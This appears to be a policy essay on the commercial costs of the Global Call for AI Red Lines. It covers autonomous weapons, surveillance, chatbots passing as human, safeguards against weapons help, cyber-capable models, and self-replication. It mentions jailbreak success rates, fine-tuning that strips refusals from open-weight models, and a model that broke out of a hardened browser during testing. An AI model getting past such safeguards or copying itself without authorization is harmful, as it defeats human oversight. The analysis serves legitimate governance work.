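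The change in the American vote is better evidence. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) does not list the United States among the fifteen countries that abstained. A year later the United States voted against. American companies were selling drones and targeting software in both years, but a new administration had taken office in between. That administration may have listened more closely to arms makers than the last one did, though showing this would take lobbying records or a minister's own words. Løvold, who would have had every reason to report an appeal to lost sales, mentions none.

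Human Rights Watch points out that many of the states that abstained in 2024 had been investing heavily in autonomous weapons. A government that has paid for a weapon and expects its enemies to have it too has reason to keep it without any company's urging. The simplest explanation of the Geneva result is that several armies want to keep the option of using these weapons. Arms makers benefit from this, and some probably encouraged it. But Russia's refusal alone was enough to prevent a mandate for a binding treaty, so there would have been no mandate that week even if every American and European manufacturer had come to support one.

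### Mass surveillance

Of the three prohibitions, the one on social scoring and mass surveillance appears to have the strongest precedent, a recommendation that all 193 member states of UNESCO (the UN's organisation for education, science and culture) adopted in 2021. They included China but not the United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018 and did not return until 2023. Governments risked little by adopting the recommendation, since no inspectors would check whether they followed it.

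The market for surveillance has continued regardless. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, used procurement contracts to compare Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests in their area. Because weather affects how readily people protest, the economists used it to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that favoured protest led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. These customers were therefore buying political control, which the red line is meant to stop.

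Companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, for commercial customers as well as for the state. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman give a reason in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). A company that works for the police may gain access to enormous amounts of video, and it can use what it learns in products for shops or banks. If mass surveillance were banned, such a company would therefore lose the contract and also some of its advantage in markets that the ban does not cover.

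In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists, again with Kao, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. An international red line would cover these exports, unlike a Chinese law on domestic policing.

The revenue at stake is harder to estimate because companies do not report income from "mass surveillance". Hikvision, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, reported revenue of about 92.5 billion yuan (roughly $13 billion) for 2024. About a seventh of that came from its division for Chinese public bodies. That share is only a rough guide to the potential loss, because it includes traffic cameras and other equipment that has little to do with tracking the population, but omits sales to foreign police forces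 and to private buildings whose cameras the police can use. The revenue at stake across the industry could easily be billions of dollars, but nobody can calculate it until negotiators define what makes surveillance "mass".

A red line on mass surveillance would cost some suppliers much more than others because existing law differs between markets. The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025, and it also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. European suppliers have therefore already lost most of the home market that a red line would take away. In China the state is both the surveillance industry's regulator and one of its largest customers. The American government has itself imposed costs on the Chinese part of the industry by restricting exports of American technology to Hikvision since 2019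 because of the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities.

The premise about cost holds here. Resistance is harder to find, since governments can simply ignore a recommendation. China would presumably resist a treaty with inspectors, and Chinese surveillance companies would have good reason to welcome its resistance. But *AI-tocracy* suggests that local officials want the technology because it prevents protests. They would still want it if the state made it and no company profited.

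### The Anthropic contract

In the cases so far, companies had something to lose if governments accepted a red line, but Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had something to lose by insisting on two. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to remove the restrictions. According to the Call's organisers, over a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to keep the same limits.

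The two sides were closer on substance than the quarrel suggests. The department said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Anthropic accepted most military work, including work on partly autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets by themselves, and that AI could make legal forms of data collection much more intrusive.

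On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally applies this label to suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other military contractors as well as to the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it respected similar limits.

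Anthropic challenged the measures in court in March, and a federal judge in California provisionally blocked them later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The rulings concerned the government's powers over its suppliers, and neither court had to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to select people to kill.

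The dispute only partly fits the economic explanation. Keeping the two restrictions did have a financial cost, as the explanation assumes. But the customer imposed that cost, and Anthropic, which stood to lose the money, defended the restrictions. An international prohibition would have reduced the cost to Anthropic, because no competitor could have offered the department what Anthropic would not.

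One company's behaviour is weak evidence about the industry. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and some of its customers and employees may like it better for having refused, so refusing may also have helped it commercially. A drone maker that depends on the department for most of its revenue could hardly have afforded to refuse.

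## AI systems that pass as human

The Global Call for AI Red Lines includes, as an example, a ban on systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a person and do not disclose that they are AI. Unlike a ban on AI nuclear launch, this could apply to a bank with a chatbot on its website. A company could still use a system that sounds human if it told people they were talking to an AI. The wording does not specify when the company must tell them, or whether silence counts as deception. For example, a telephone system that introduces itself in a warm voice as Emma can mislead a customer without making any false statement about what it is.

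Companies that use chatbots to serve customers, such as banks, shops and travel firms, would bear most of the cost. Frontier developers would lose money only indirectly, if those companies bought less AI.

### Three readings

Negotiators could require a label that identifies the system as AI before a conversation begins. They could settle for a truthful answer when someone asks whether it is AI. Or they could forbid human-like claims altogether, as supporters of the Call proposed in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Under that proposal, a system could never pose as a real individual, imply that it has a body or talk as if it were in the room with the user. A label would not excuse a breach, so a chatbot marked "AI" would break the rule if it apologised for a late reply by saying it had been at lunch.

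California's AB 410, introduced in 2025, would have required bots to disclose their identity before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked and refrain from misrepresenting themselves as human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The bill never got past the Senate Appropriations Committee.

How much each requirement would cost depends on the product. The table gives rough expectations for four of them.

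| Product | Label at the start | Truthful answer when asked | No human-like claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales caller | Some customers hang up or buy less | Loses some of the customers who ask | Must also drop any invented life story |
| Customer-service agent | More customers ask for a person | Almost no cost | Some rewriting of scripts |
| Companion app | Almost no cost | Occasionally breaks the illusion | Loses much of what users pay for |
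| Cloned voice | Little cost for licensed voices | Little cost, since few listeners ask | Hard to use in conversation |

Labeling a customer-service agent as AI should lose a company few sales, because a customer who wants a refund mostly cares whether the refund arrives. The label might still raise staff costs if more customers ask for a person. The committee cites one company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately.

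Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, chose an AI and hardly need a label. But a virtual girlfriend who describes the rain on her window implies that she physically exists, and banning such remarks would remove much of the product's appeal. Negotiators would probably need an exception for fiction, or the ban would also cover a talking detective in a video game.

The commercial interests at stake in voice cloning depend largely on whether the person whose voice is cloned has consented. A criminal who telephones a woman in her grandson's voice is already committing fraud, and few governments would defend his lost income as a commercial interest. An airline that pays an actor to use her voice on its phone line could add a label saying that the voice is AI-generated. However, the supporters' separate red line on using AI to impersonate a person has no exception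 for people who have agreed to it, so the airline would need negotiators to add one.

### What disclosure costs

*Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured and offered loan renewals. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. The drop in purchases was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later in the call or the customer had previous experience with AI.

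Even if that figure still held, it would overstate what a company loses, because the company can go back to human callers. Suppose a company makes 100,000 calls, earns $50 per sale before calling costs, and pays $0.10 for each chatbot call or $0.60 for each human call.

| Caller | Sales | Earnings from sales | Cost of calls | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot without disclosure | 2,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
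| Chatbot with disclosure | 406 | $20,300 | $10,000 | $10,300 |
| Proficient human | 2,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

If a disclosure rule came in, the firm's profit would fall by $79,700 if it kept the chatbot, or by $50,000 if it hired people instead, which is the amount it had been saving on wages. A disclosure rule can't cost a firm more than the extra profit it made by using the chatbot rather than the best lawful alternative.

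The 2019 result is mostly out of date, because the chatbots followed a script and many of the customers had probably never talked to a capable AI system. Newer field experiments suggest a smaller loss, though each measures something slightly different.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot dispatcher called 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start of the call reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech raised that probability by over 5.6% and drivers' intention to accept an order by over 10.1%. The paper reports that outcomes still improved when the chatbot used these words and also disclosed its identity. Filler words such as "um" therefore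 have commercial value, and under the strictest reading negotiators would have to decide whether using them counts as claiming to be human.

The 11% fall is far smaller than the 80% fall, but the two are hard to compare because one involved drivers answering offers of work and the other involved customers buying loans. The driver experiment is also older than its publication date suggests. Judging by the journal's manuscript number, the paper was submitted in 2022, before today's voice systems.

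The largest recent trial, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), tested a text-chat sales agent from Tannenbaum's company. On 100 websites between May and September 2026, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see either no sales agent or one that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. The agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). On 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who talked to the agent went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. A conversation cost $0.06 with the agent and $3.40 with a person.

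Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, and many of the sites came through his network. He does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. No visitor met an agent that hid that it was an AI, so the trial cannot show what disclosure cost. It does suggest that a company can obey a disclosure rule and still make good money from the chatbot. That may be easier on a website, where visitors choose whether to start chatting, than on an unexpected phone call.

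*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the label more directly. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. The bot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, a statistically equivalent result. The label added little information, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. In the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

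The subject was politics, and persuading someone of a policy is different from selling them a product. Still, a label is unlikely to drive away customers who already know they are dealing with an AI. That reasoning is weaker on the telephone, where a good synthetic voice may still fool people. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a telephone agent modelled on top human sellers. In blind tests it came close to human performance in the routine parts of a call but was worse at persuasion. None of these experiments compares purchases after calls from a current voice model with and without disclosure, so the cost of disclosure for phone sales remains uncertain.

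Some researchers are looking for ways to make disclosure less costly. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field experiment to test whether an extra sentence explaining the use of AI keeps customers from hanging up on automated service calls.

Companies may have more reason to worry about a wider rule that could follow the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the bot's instructions as well as the label, including its aim and the order to hide it. This cut the change in opinion by about half, to 6.3 points, and made people think worse of the campaign behind the bot. The researchers conclude that regulation must address the aim of a persuasive system. A company that could accept disclosing that its bot is an AI might oppose disclosing that the bot is instructed to sell the more expensive product. This is a credible example of precedent cost because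 the wider rule has already been proposed, though companies would also need to have had it in mind.

### What the law already requires

Several governments had restricted AI that passes as human, or were about to, by the Call's deadline at the end of 2026.

| Rule | In force | Whom it covers | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | Make sure users know they are dealing with AI |
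| California, SB 1001 | 2019 | Anyone using an online bot to promote a sale or influence a vote | Do not deceive people about the bot's identity |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled |
| California, AB 1609 | Expected 1 January 2027 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | Never present a customer-service chatbot as human |
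| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Warn against excessive use and act on signs of addiction |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act already requires the label, unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. An international rule with the same content would therefore add little direct cost for a company that sells in the EU. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the existing robocall law, so a telemarketer generally needs a person's consent before calling them with one.

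California has made its rules one product at a time. SB 1001 covers online bots and exempts anyone who discloses that they are using one. SB 243 covers companion chatbots and requires an operator who knows that a user is a minor to remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* says that people harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A separate law requires visible and hidden disclosures for synthetic audio and other generated content. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that California moved that law's compliance deadline to 2 August 2026.

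AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, shows that companies objected to obligations beyond disclosure. It also requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or offer an appointment within one business day. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) sets penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A telephone workers' union sponsored the bill, and 22 organisations, nearly all of them business groups, opposed it.

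Internet Works, the only opponent whose argument the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, objected to the cost of human support and the limits on waiting times. It did not object in that passage to disclosing the use of a chatbot, though other opponents may have done so elsewhere. Between the June version and the final law, legislators widened the exemption for business-to-business lines but left the disclosure duty almost unchanged, which suggests that disclosure was not the main dispute.

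### What ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew

China's rules had a more visible effect on products. They cover services that simulate human personality and communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction", but not customer-service bots and workplace assistants that don't provide it. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance announced it would switch off the customised agents in its chatbot Doubao on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Alibaba announced that it would remove human-like and user-created agents from its chatbot Qwen on 10 July and Qwen's other agent functions on 15 July. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature from its chatbot Yuanbao in June, and puts Doubao's audience at over 300 million monthly users.

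*ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, in The Straits Times, reports that the most popular agents on such platforms included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop idols. Someone who builds a virtual boyfriend knows that it is software. ByteDance could have labelled it as AI, or had it answer truthfully when asked, without removing it, so the withdrawals are little evidence of what disclosure would cost. They are better evidence of what a ban on human-like behaviour might do, although the Chinese rules mainly address emotional dependence and its exploitation, and are much less concerned with deception.

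The revenue lost may have been modest. ByteDance attributed the change to "product function adjustments" and directed users to a separate companion app, so it was still in that business. An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on services "with limited commercial viability". If he was right, the rules ended a feature that was already doing poorly. Some companies warned that rigid rules would impede innovation, but the government introduced them anyway.

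### From national laws to a treaty

Governments have legislated on impersonation even though such laws can cost companies money, while six nuclear-armed states voted against human control over nuclear command systems, where the commercial cost was close to zero. If cost were the main obstacle to red lines, one would expect the reverse. Disclosure rules may have been easier to pass because their cost is spread across many businesses, most of which would lose little. Few of them have reason to fight the rules as hard as a frontier developer might fight a rule aimed at its only product.

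A defender of the economic explanation can reply that legislators chose the version that cost companies little. They required labels where people might otherwise be misled, while AB 410, which went further, stalled in committee. This is a fair argument against a treaty that adopts the strictest reading, but a poor one against an international rule on labels. Appropriations committees also stop bills for many reasons, so AB 410's failure to advance does not prove that companies killed it.

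National rules also differ from a treaty in ways that matter to companies. California can exempt businesses with revenue below $500 million, and China can leave out customer-service bots, whereas a red line is supposed to hold under all circumstances. If the costs turn out to be high, a treaty is harder to change than a national law because other governments have to agree. A company willing to display a label might still object to the treaty's auditors, especially if it had to prove before release that its system could never pass as human.

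In one respect, companies should find a treaty easier to accept than a national law. If disclosure loses sales, an honest seller is better off when its foreign competitors have to disclose too. A multinational that already labels its chatbots for European customers has also paid for most of the work. The premise that disclosure costs companies money holds for some phone sales and, under the strictest reading, for companion apps. It looks very weak for a simple label on text chat, and the record in California shows little sign of the resistance we would expect if the economic explanation were right.

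### Children and mass persuasion

The two examples that the organisers added later are more likely to affect large sources of revenue. Besides the recurring expense of child-rights assessments, a broad ban on manipulative interactions with minors could limit the features that keep children using companion apps, educational chatbots and talking toys. California has again acted without a treaty: Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* lists SB 1119, on children's safety and companion chatbots, among the bills signed in 2026. The addition on persuasion could affect political consultants as well as advertisers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested five leading models on 2,012 participants in two shopping experiments and found that chatbots could steer people towards sponsored products. An explicit warning and a "Sponsored"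 label did not seem enough to make the persuasion recognisable. Retailers would pay well for that ability, and a ban that covered it could cost them and the chatbots' owners a great deal of advertising income. As drafted, however, the red line covers only superhuman persuasion used to manipulate large populations, so an assistant that recommends a more expensive product would probably remain legal unless negotiators defined manipulation very broadly.

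## Weapons help, cyberattack, self-replication and shutdown

The other four of the original eight examples concern how AI systems behave. They would bind frontier developers, which earn much of their money from a few very capable models. Each prohibition depends on a word or two that negotiators could read narrowly, at little cost to most developers, or so broadly that developers would have to withdraw the best models on the market.

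| Example | Narrow reading | Likely cost | Wide reading | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons of mass destruction | With its safeguards on, the system gives no substantial help | Small, except for open-weight developers | The model could not help even with its safeguards off | Sales of the leading models |
| Malicious cyber use | No release without safeguards and checks on customers | Some lost customers and irritated users | No release that a skilled attacker could abuse | Sales of the leading models |
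| Self-replication and self-improvement | A person approves the research programme | Almost none | A person approves each step | Much of the speed that AI adds to AI research |
| Termination principle | Whoever runs a copy can stop it | Small, apart from monitoring | The developer can stop every copy | All published models |

A hypothetical developer helps to put amounts on some of these entries. It earns $30 billion a year and spends $10 billion on computing to answer customers' requests and another $5 billion running models for its own research.

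### Help with weapons of mass destruction

Nobody pays a developer for help with a biological weapon, so on the narrow reading this red line has no direct cost. The compliance cost comes from safeguards. A developer trains its model to refuse such requests, then adds classifiers. These are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block anything that looks like weapons work. Classifiers use computing power on every conversation, though nearly all conversations are innocent. They also sometimes block harmless questions, such as a student asking how anthrax spreads.

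Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the company's system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a redesigned system added about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The redesign saves money by running a cheap check first and passing only suspicious conversations to a more expensive one.

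Applied to the invented developer, the two sets of figures give very different bills.

| Classifiers | Extra computing | Revenue lost to wrong refusals | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 version | $2.37 billion | $114 million | $2.48 billion |
| 2026 version | $100 million | $15 million | $115 million |

The third column is based on the assumption that a developer loses revenue in proportion to the requests it wrongly refuses. This probably overstates the loss from most users, who will rephrase the question. It may understate the loss from biologists. If they send 1% of all requests and receive all the wrong refusals, the average rate of 0.05% becomes 5% for them, and a drug company whose staff are wrongly refused one time in twenty may well switch to another developer.

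Even the $115 million is mostly not a cost of the red line, because leading developers already pay for such safeguards. OpenAI assesses its models under its Preparedness Framework, which has two danger levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to having sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and during development at the Critical level. A treaty with the same requirements would cost OpenAI little, but a competitor without classifiers would have to start paying for them.

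OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not cover them as fully as biological and chemical weapons. One reason is that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the danger by itself. To check compliance with this part of the red line, governments would have to do some of the testing or give developers access to classified information. This would inconvenience developers, but governments would pay most of the expense.

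### What "facilitate" could cover

The wide reading comes from the word "facilitate". The Call's example would forbid deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", but does not specify how much help is too much. On that reading, a model that explains a textbook chapter on microbiology slightly facilitates weapons development, as do the textbook and a search engine.

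The organisers could have borrowed a threshold from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists from China and Western countries agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concerns systems that "substantially increase" someone's ability to design such weapons. "Substantially" is also vague, but it at least excludes the kind of help a textbook gives.

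OpenAI's threshold is more definite. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, OpenAI placed its newest models of 2025 at the high end of this risk. OpenAI was selling those models. It assesses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so the rating describes what the model could do without its safeguards.

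Whether such a model "facilitates" weapons therefore depends on whether inspectors test it with its safeguards on or off. OpenAI can argue that its product complies if the safeguards are on during testing. Without them, the leading models of 2025 may already have crossed the red line when the Call appeared, and their successors are certainly at least as capable in biology. The hypothetical developer would then have to withdraw the models that earn most of its $30 billion, or replace them with newly trained ones that are much worse at biology.

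A company lawyer reading the example in September 2025 can't rule out the second version from the wording, though it is hard to imagine a government knowingly agreeing to it. The word "facilitate" gives a developer a better reason for alarm than anything in the nuclear or impersonation examples. The organisers leave the definitions to specialists and point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began to list ways AI could be misused for chemical weapons in a March 2026 report.

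### Developers that publish their models

Testing with safeguards on does not help developers of open-weight models much, because users may remove the safeguards. A company that hosts its model on its own computers can check every request, suspend suspicious customers and improve a classifier overnight. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it gives this control to whoever downloads them. They can run the model without the classifiers. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but a little more training on examples of compliance can remove most of them, at very little cost compared with building the model.

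A partial remedy is for developers to remove dangerous material from the training text before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological threats. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the filtering did no visible damage to their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation. The study also used fairly small models, and a much more capable one might infer some of what the filter had removed.

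A narrow red line on weapons therefore costs an open-weight developer more than it costs competitors that only host their models. If the developer's model would give substantial help once somebody had removed the refusals, the developer has to filter the training data successfully or stop publishing the weights. If it stopped publishing, it could still sell access to the model on its own servers, but it would lose the customers who chose the model because they could run it on their own premises, and the publicity that a free model brings. For a small, little-known company, that publicity may be worth more than the sales.

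The burden would fall heavily on Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. One of them, Z.ai, nonetheless signed the Call. It may have expected the narrow reading, or thought its models were not yet capable enough to be affected.

Hosted competitors, by contrast, might gain from such a rule. If a treaty removed free models that are nearly as good as paid ones, some of their users would have to start paying. A developer that lobbied for a strict red line on weapons could sincerely fear a pandemic and still improve its market position.

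### Selling a model that can attack

As the organisers first worded it, the cyber prohibition covers only the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could still build such an agent, use it in its own offices and sell it to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked.

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The researchers developed the attacks to show which flaws needed fixing, and OpenAI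 reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the Linux search cost $1.2 million, which works out at about $1,270 per flaw. Security firms charge far more than that for a few days' work, so the ability has obvious commercial value. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists the price as $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written (a token is a word or part of one). The directory describes these prices as well above those of OpenAI's general models. A task that involves reading 10 million tokens and writing 1 million would cost $300. On the narrow reading, the red line would not affect any of this business.

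Restricted sale still costs the developer money, because it has to vet its customers and turns away some honest ones. The Vanguard USA relays a complaint from security researchers that the limits on one of OpenAI's access programmes put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. A treaty that also stopped the publication of dangerous open-weight models would weaken that complaint, although copies people had already downloaded would remain in use.

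### GPT-6 Astra

It is easy to restrict a specialist model for a few hundred security teams, but much harder to restrict a general model such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of autumn 2026, which millions of people use for office work and which is also excellent at hacking.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. A model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. OpenAI's specialists had watched Astra break out of the protected area of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. During one test, it found and used two previously unknown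 flaws.

OpenAI began to release Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme. The model refuses requests for such work from everyone else. In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including classifiers and tighter rules for suspicious accounts.

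OpenAI warned customers that these safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user can review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI did not say how often this happens. If the invented developer lost 1% of its revenue this way, it would lose $300 million a year, more than twice what it pays for the newer weapons classifiers.

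On the narrow reading, Astra's release respected the cyber red line because OpenAI controlled who could use the dangerous abilities. A stricter negotiator might argue that a release is uncontrolled if a skilled attacker can still obtain forbidden help. In OpenAI's test, 8.5% of the tricks worked on Astra before the other safeguards were applied, and no developer can promise that nobody will ever get past every safeguard. On that stricter reading, OpenAI could not have sold Astra at all and would have lost all the revenue from a flagship model.

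### The promise to halt

The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites OpenAI's framework as a sign that companies have started to put such red lines into practice. For models at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the quoted passage requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

That wording comes from the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which also applies it to the Critical levels for biology and self-improvement. The condition is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI has to halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides which safeguards are adequate, after recommendations from an internal safety group.

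OpenAI's actions in August 2026 resembled a halt in some respects. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let compliant work continue. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. By the time it formally designated Astra as Critical, it had described its safeguards and judged them sufficient.

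So OpenAI can claim that it met the condition, because none of its models carried the Critical label without matching safeguards. But Astra was presumably just as capable in the weeks before it got the label, and its development slowed but never stopped completely. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, and the announcement of 1 September applies the two tests from the 2025 edition without mentioning a new edition. On a generous reading, OpenAI kept to the letter of its promise, but most visitors to the campaign's page would expect "halt" to mean more than what OpenAI did.

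The episode is a useful test of cost because the promise is close to what a treaty might contain. Keeping the promise this way delayed a flagship model by some weeks and took a lot of engineering time. If the delay was a month and the model would have earned $500 million in that month, the developer lost at most $500 million, and less if customers kept paying for the older model meanwhile. That is a substantial sum, but a small fraction of what the wide reading would cost.

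The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI evidently foresaw that safeguards could put it at a disadvantage if rivals did without them. A red line that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for this exception.

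### Copying and improving without permission

The self-replication example would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Self-replication and self-improvement have very different commercial value.

Hardly anyone would pay for a model that copies itself to new computers on its own initiative. The closest product on the market is an agent that starts several copies of itself to divide up a large task. The customer has asked for the work and pays for the copies, so a general approval at the start would cover them. The product would be tedious to use if a person had to approve each copy, but a developer could let customers approve a maximum number in advance.

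Self-improvement is different, because developers increasingly use AI to build better AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The figure is not an independent measurement, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

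Both companies use this research to make their next product and don't sell it directly, so a restriction would delay that product rather than reduce current sales. The length of the delay depends on what counts as "explicit human authorization".

If a general approval is enough, a research director could sign a plan that allows AI agents to improve the company's training methods over the next three months. The company would comply because a human explicitly authorized the work, and it would carry on exactly as before. The red line would cost the company almost nothing, but it would also do very little, since a director could approve a programme that nobody understood in detail.

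Now suppose that a person must approve every change. The invented developer runs 1,000 research agents, each of which proposes 20 changes a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each proposal. Reviewing the 20,000 proposals takes about 1,670 hours a day, which requires 208 reviewers working full time. At $200 an hour, they cost about $83 million over 250 working days. The developer could afford that, but the delay would be more serious, because agents working overnight would have to wait until reviewers arrived in the morning. If the next model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year and the approvals postponed it by three months, the company would lose $1.25 billion in revenue, about 15 times what it paid the reviewers.

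A middle option is to require people to approve only the large steps, such as the start of a major training run or the first use of a new model in research. Anthropic announced something similar on 30 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. A developer that trained such a model every four months would lose the newest model's help for about an eighth of the time, but it could use the previous model in the meantime, so the loss would be noticeable but bearable.

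The organisers took this red line from a statement by scientists at the IDAIS meeting, whose version was stricter. The scientists wanted no system to be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring assistance would rule out fully automated research, even if a person had approved the plan. The scientists also included the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. The Call's example covers only systems that improve "themselves", so a company might argue that it doesn't apply to a model that designs its successor. Negotiators would probably close this gap, because otherwise most of what the prohibition is meant to prevent would be allowed.

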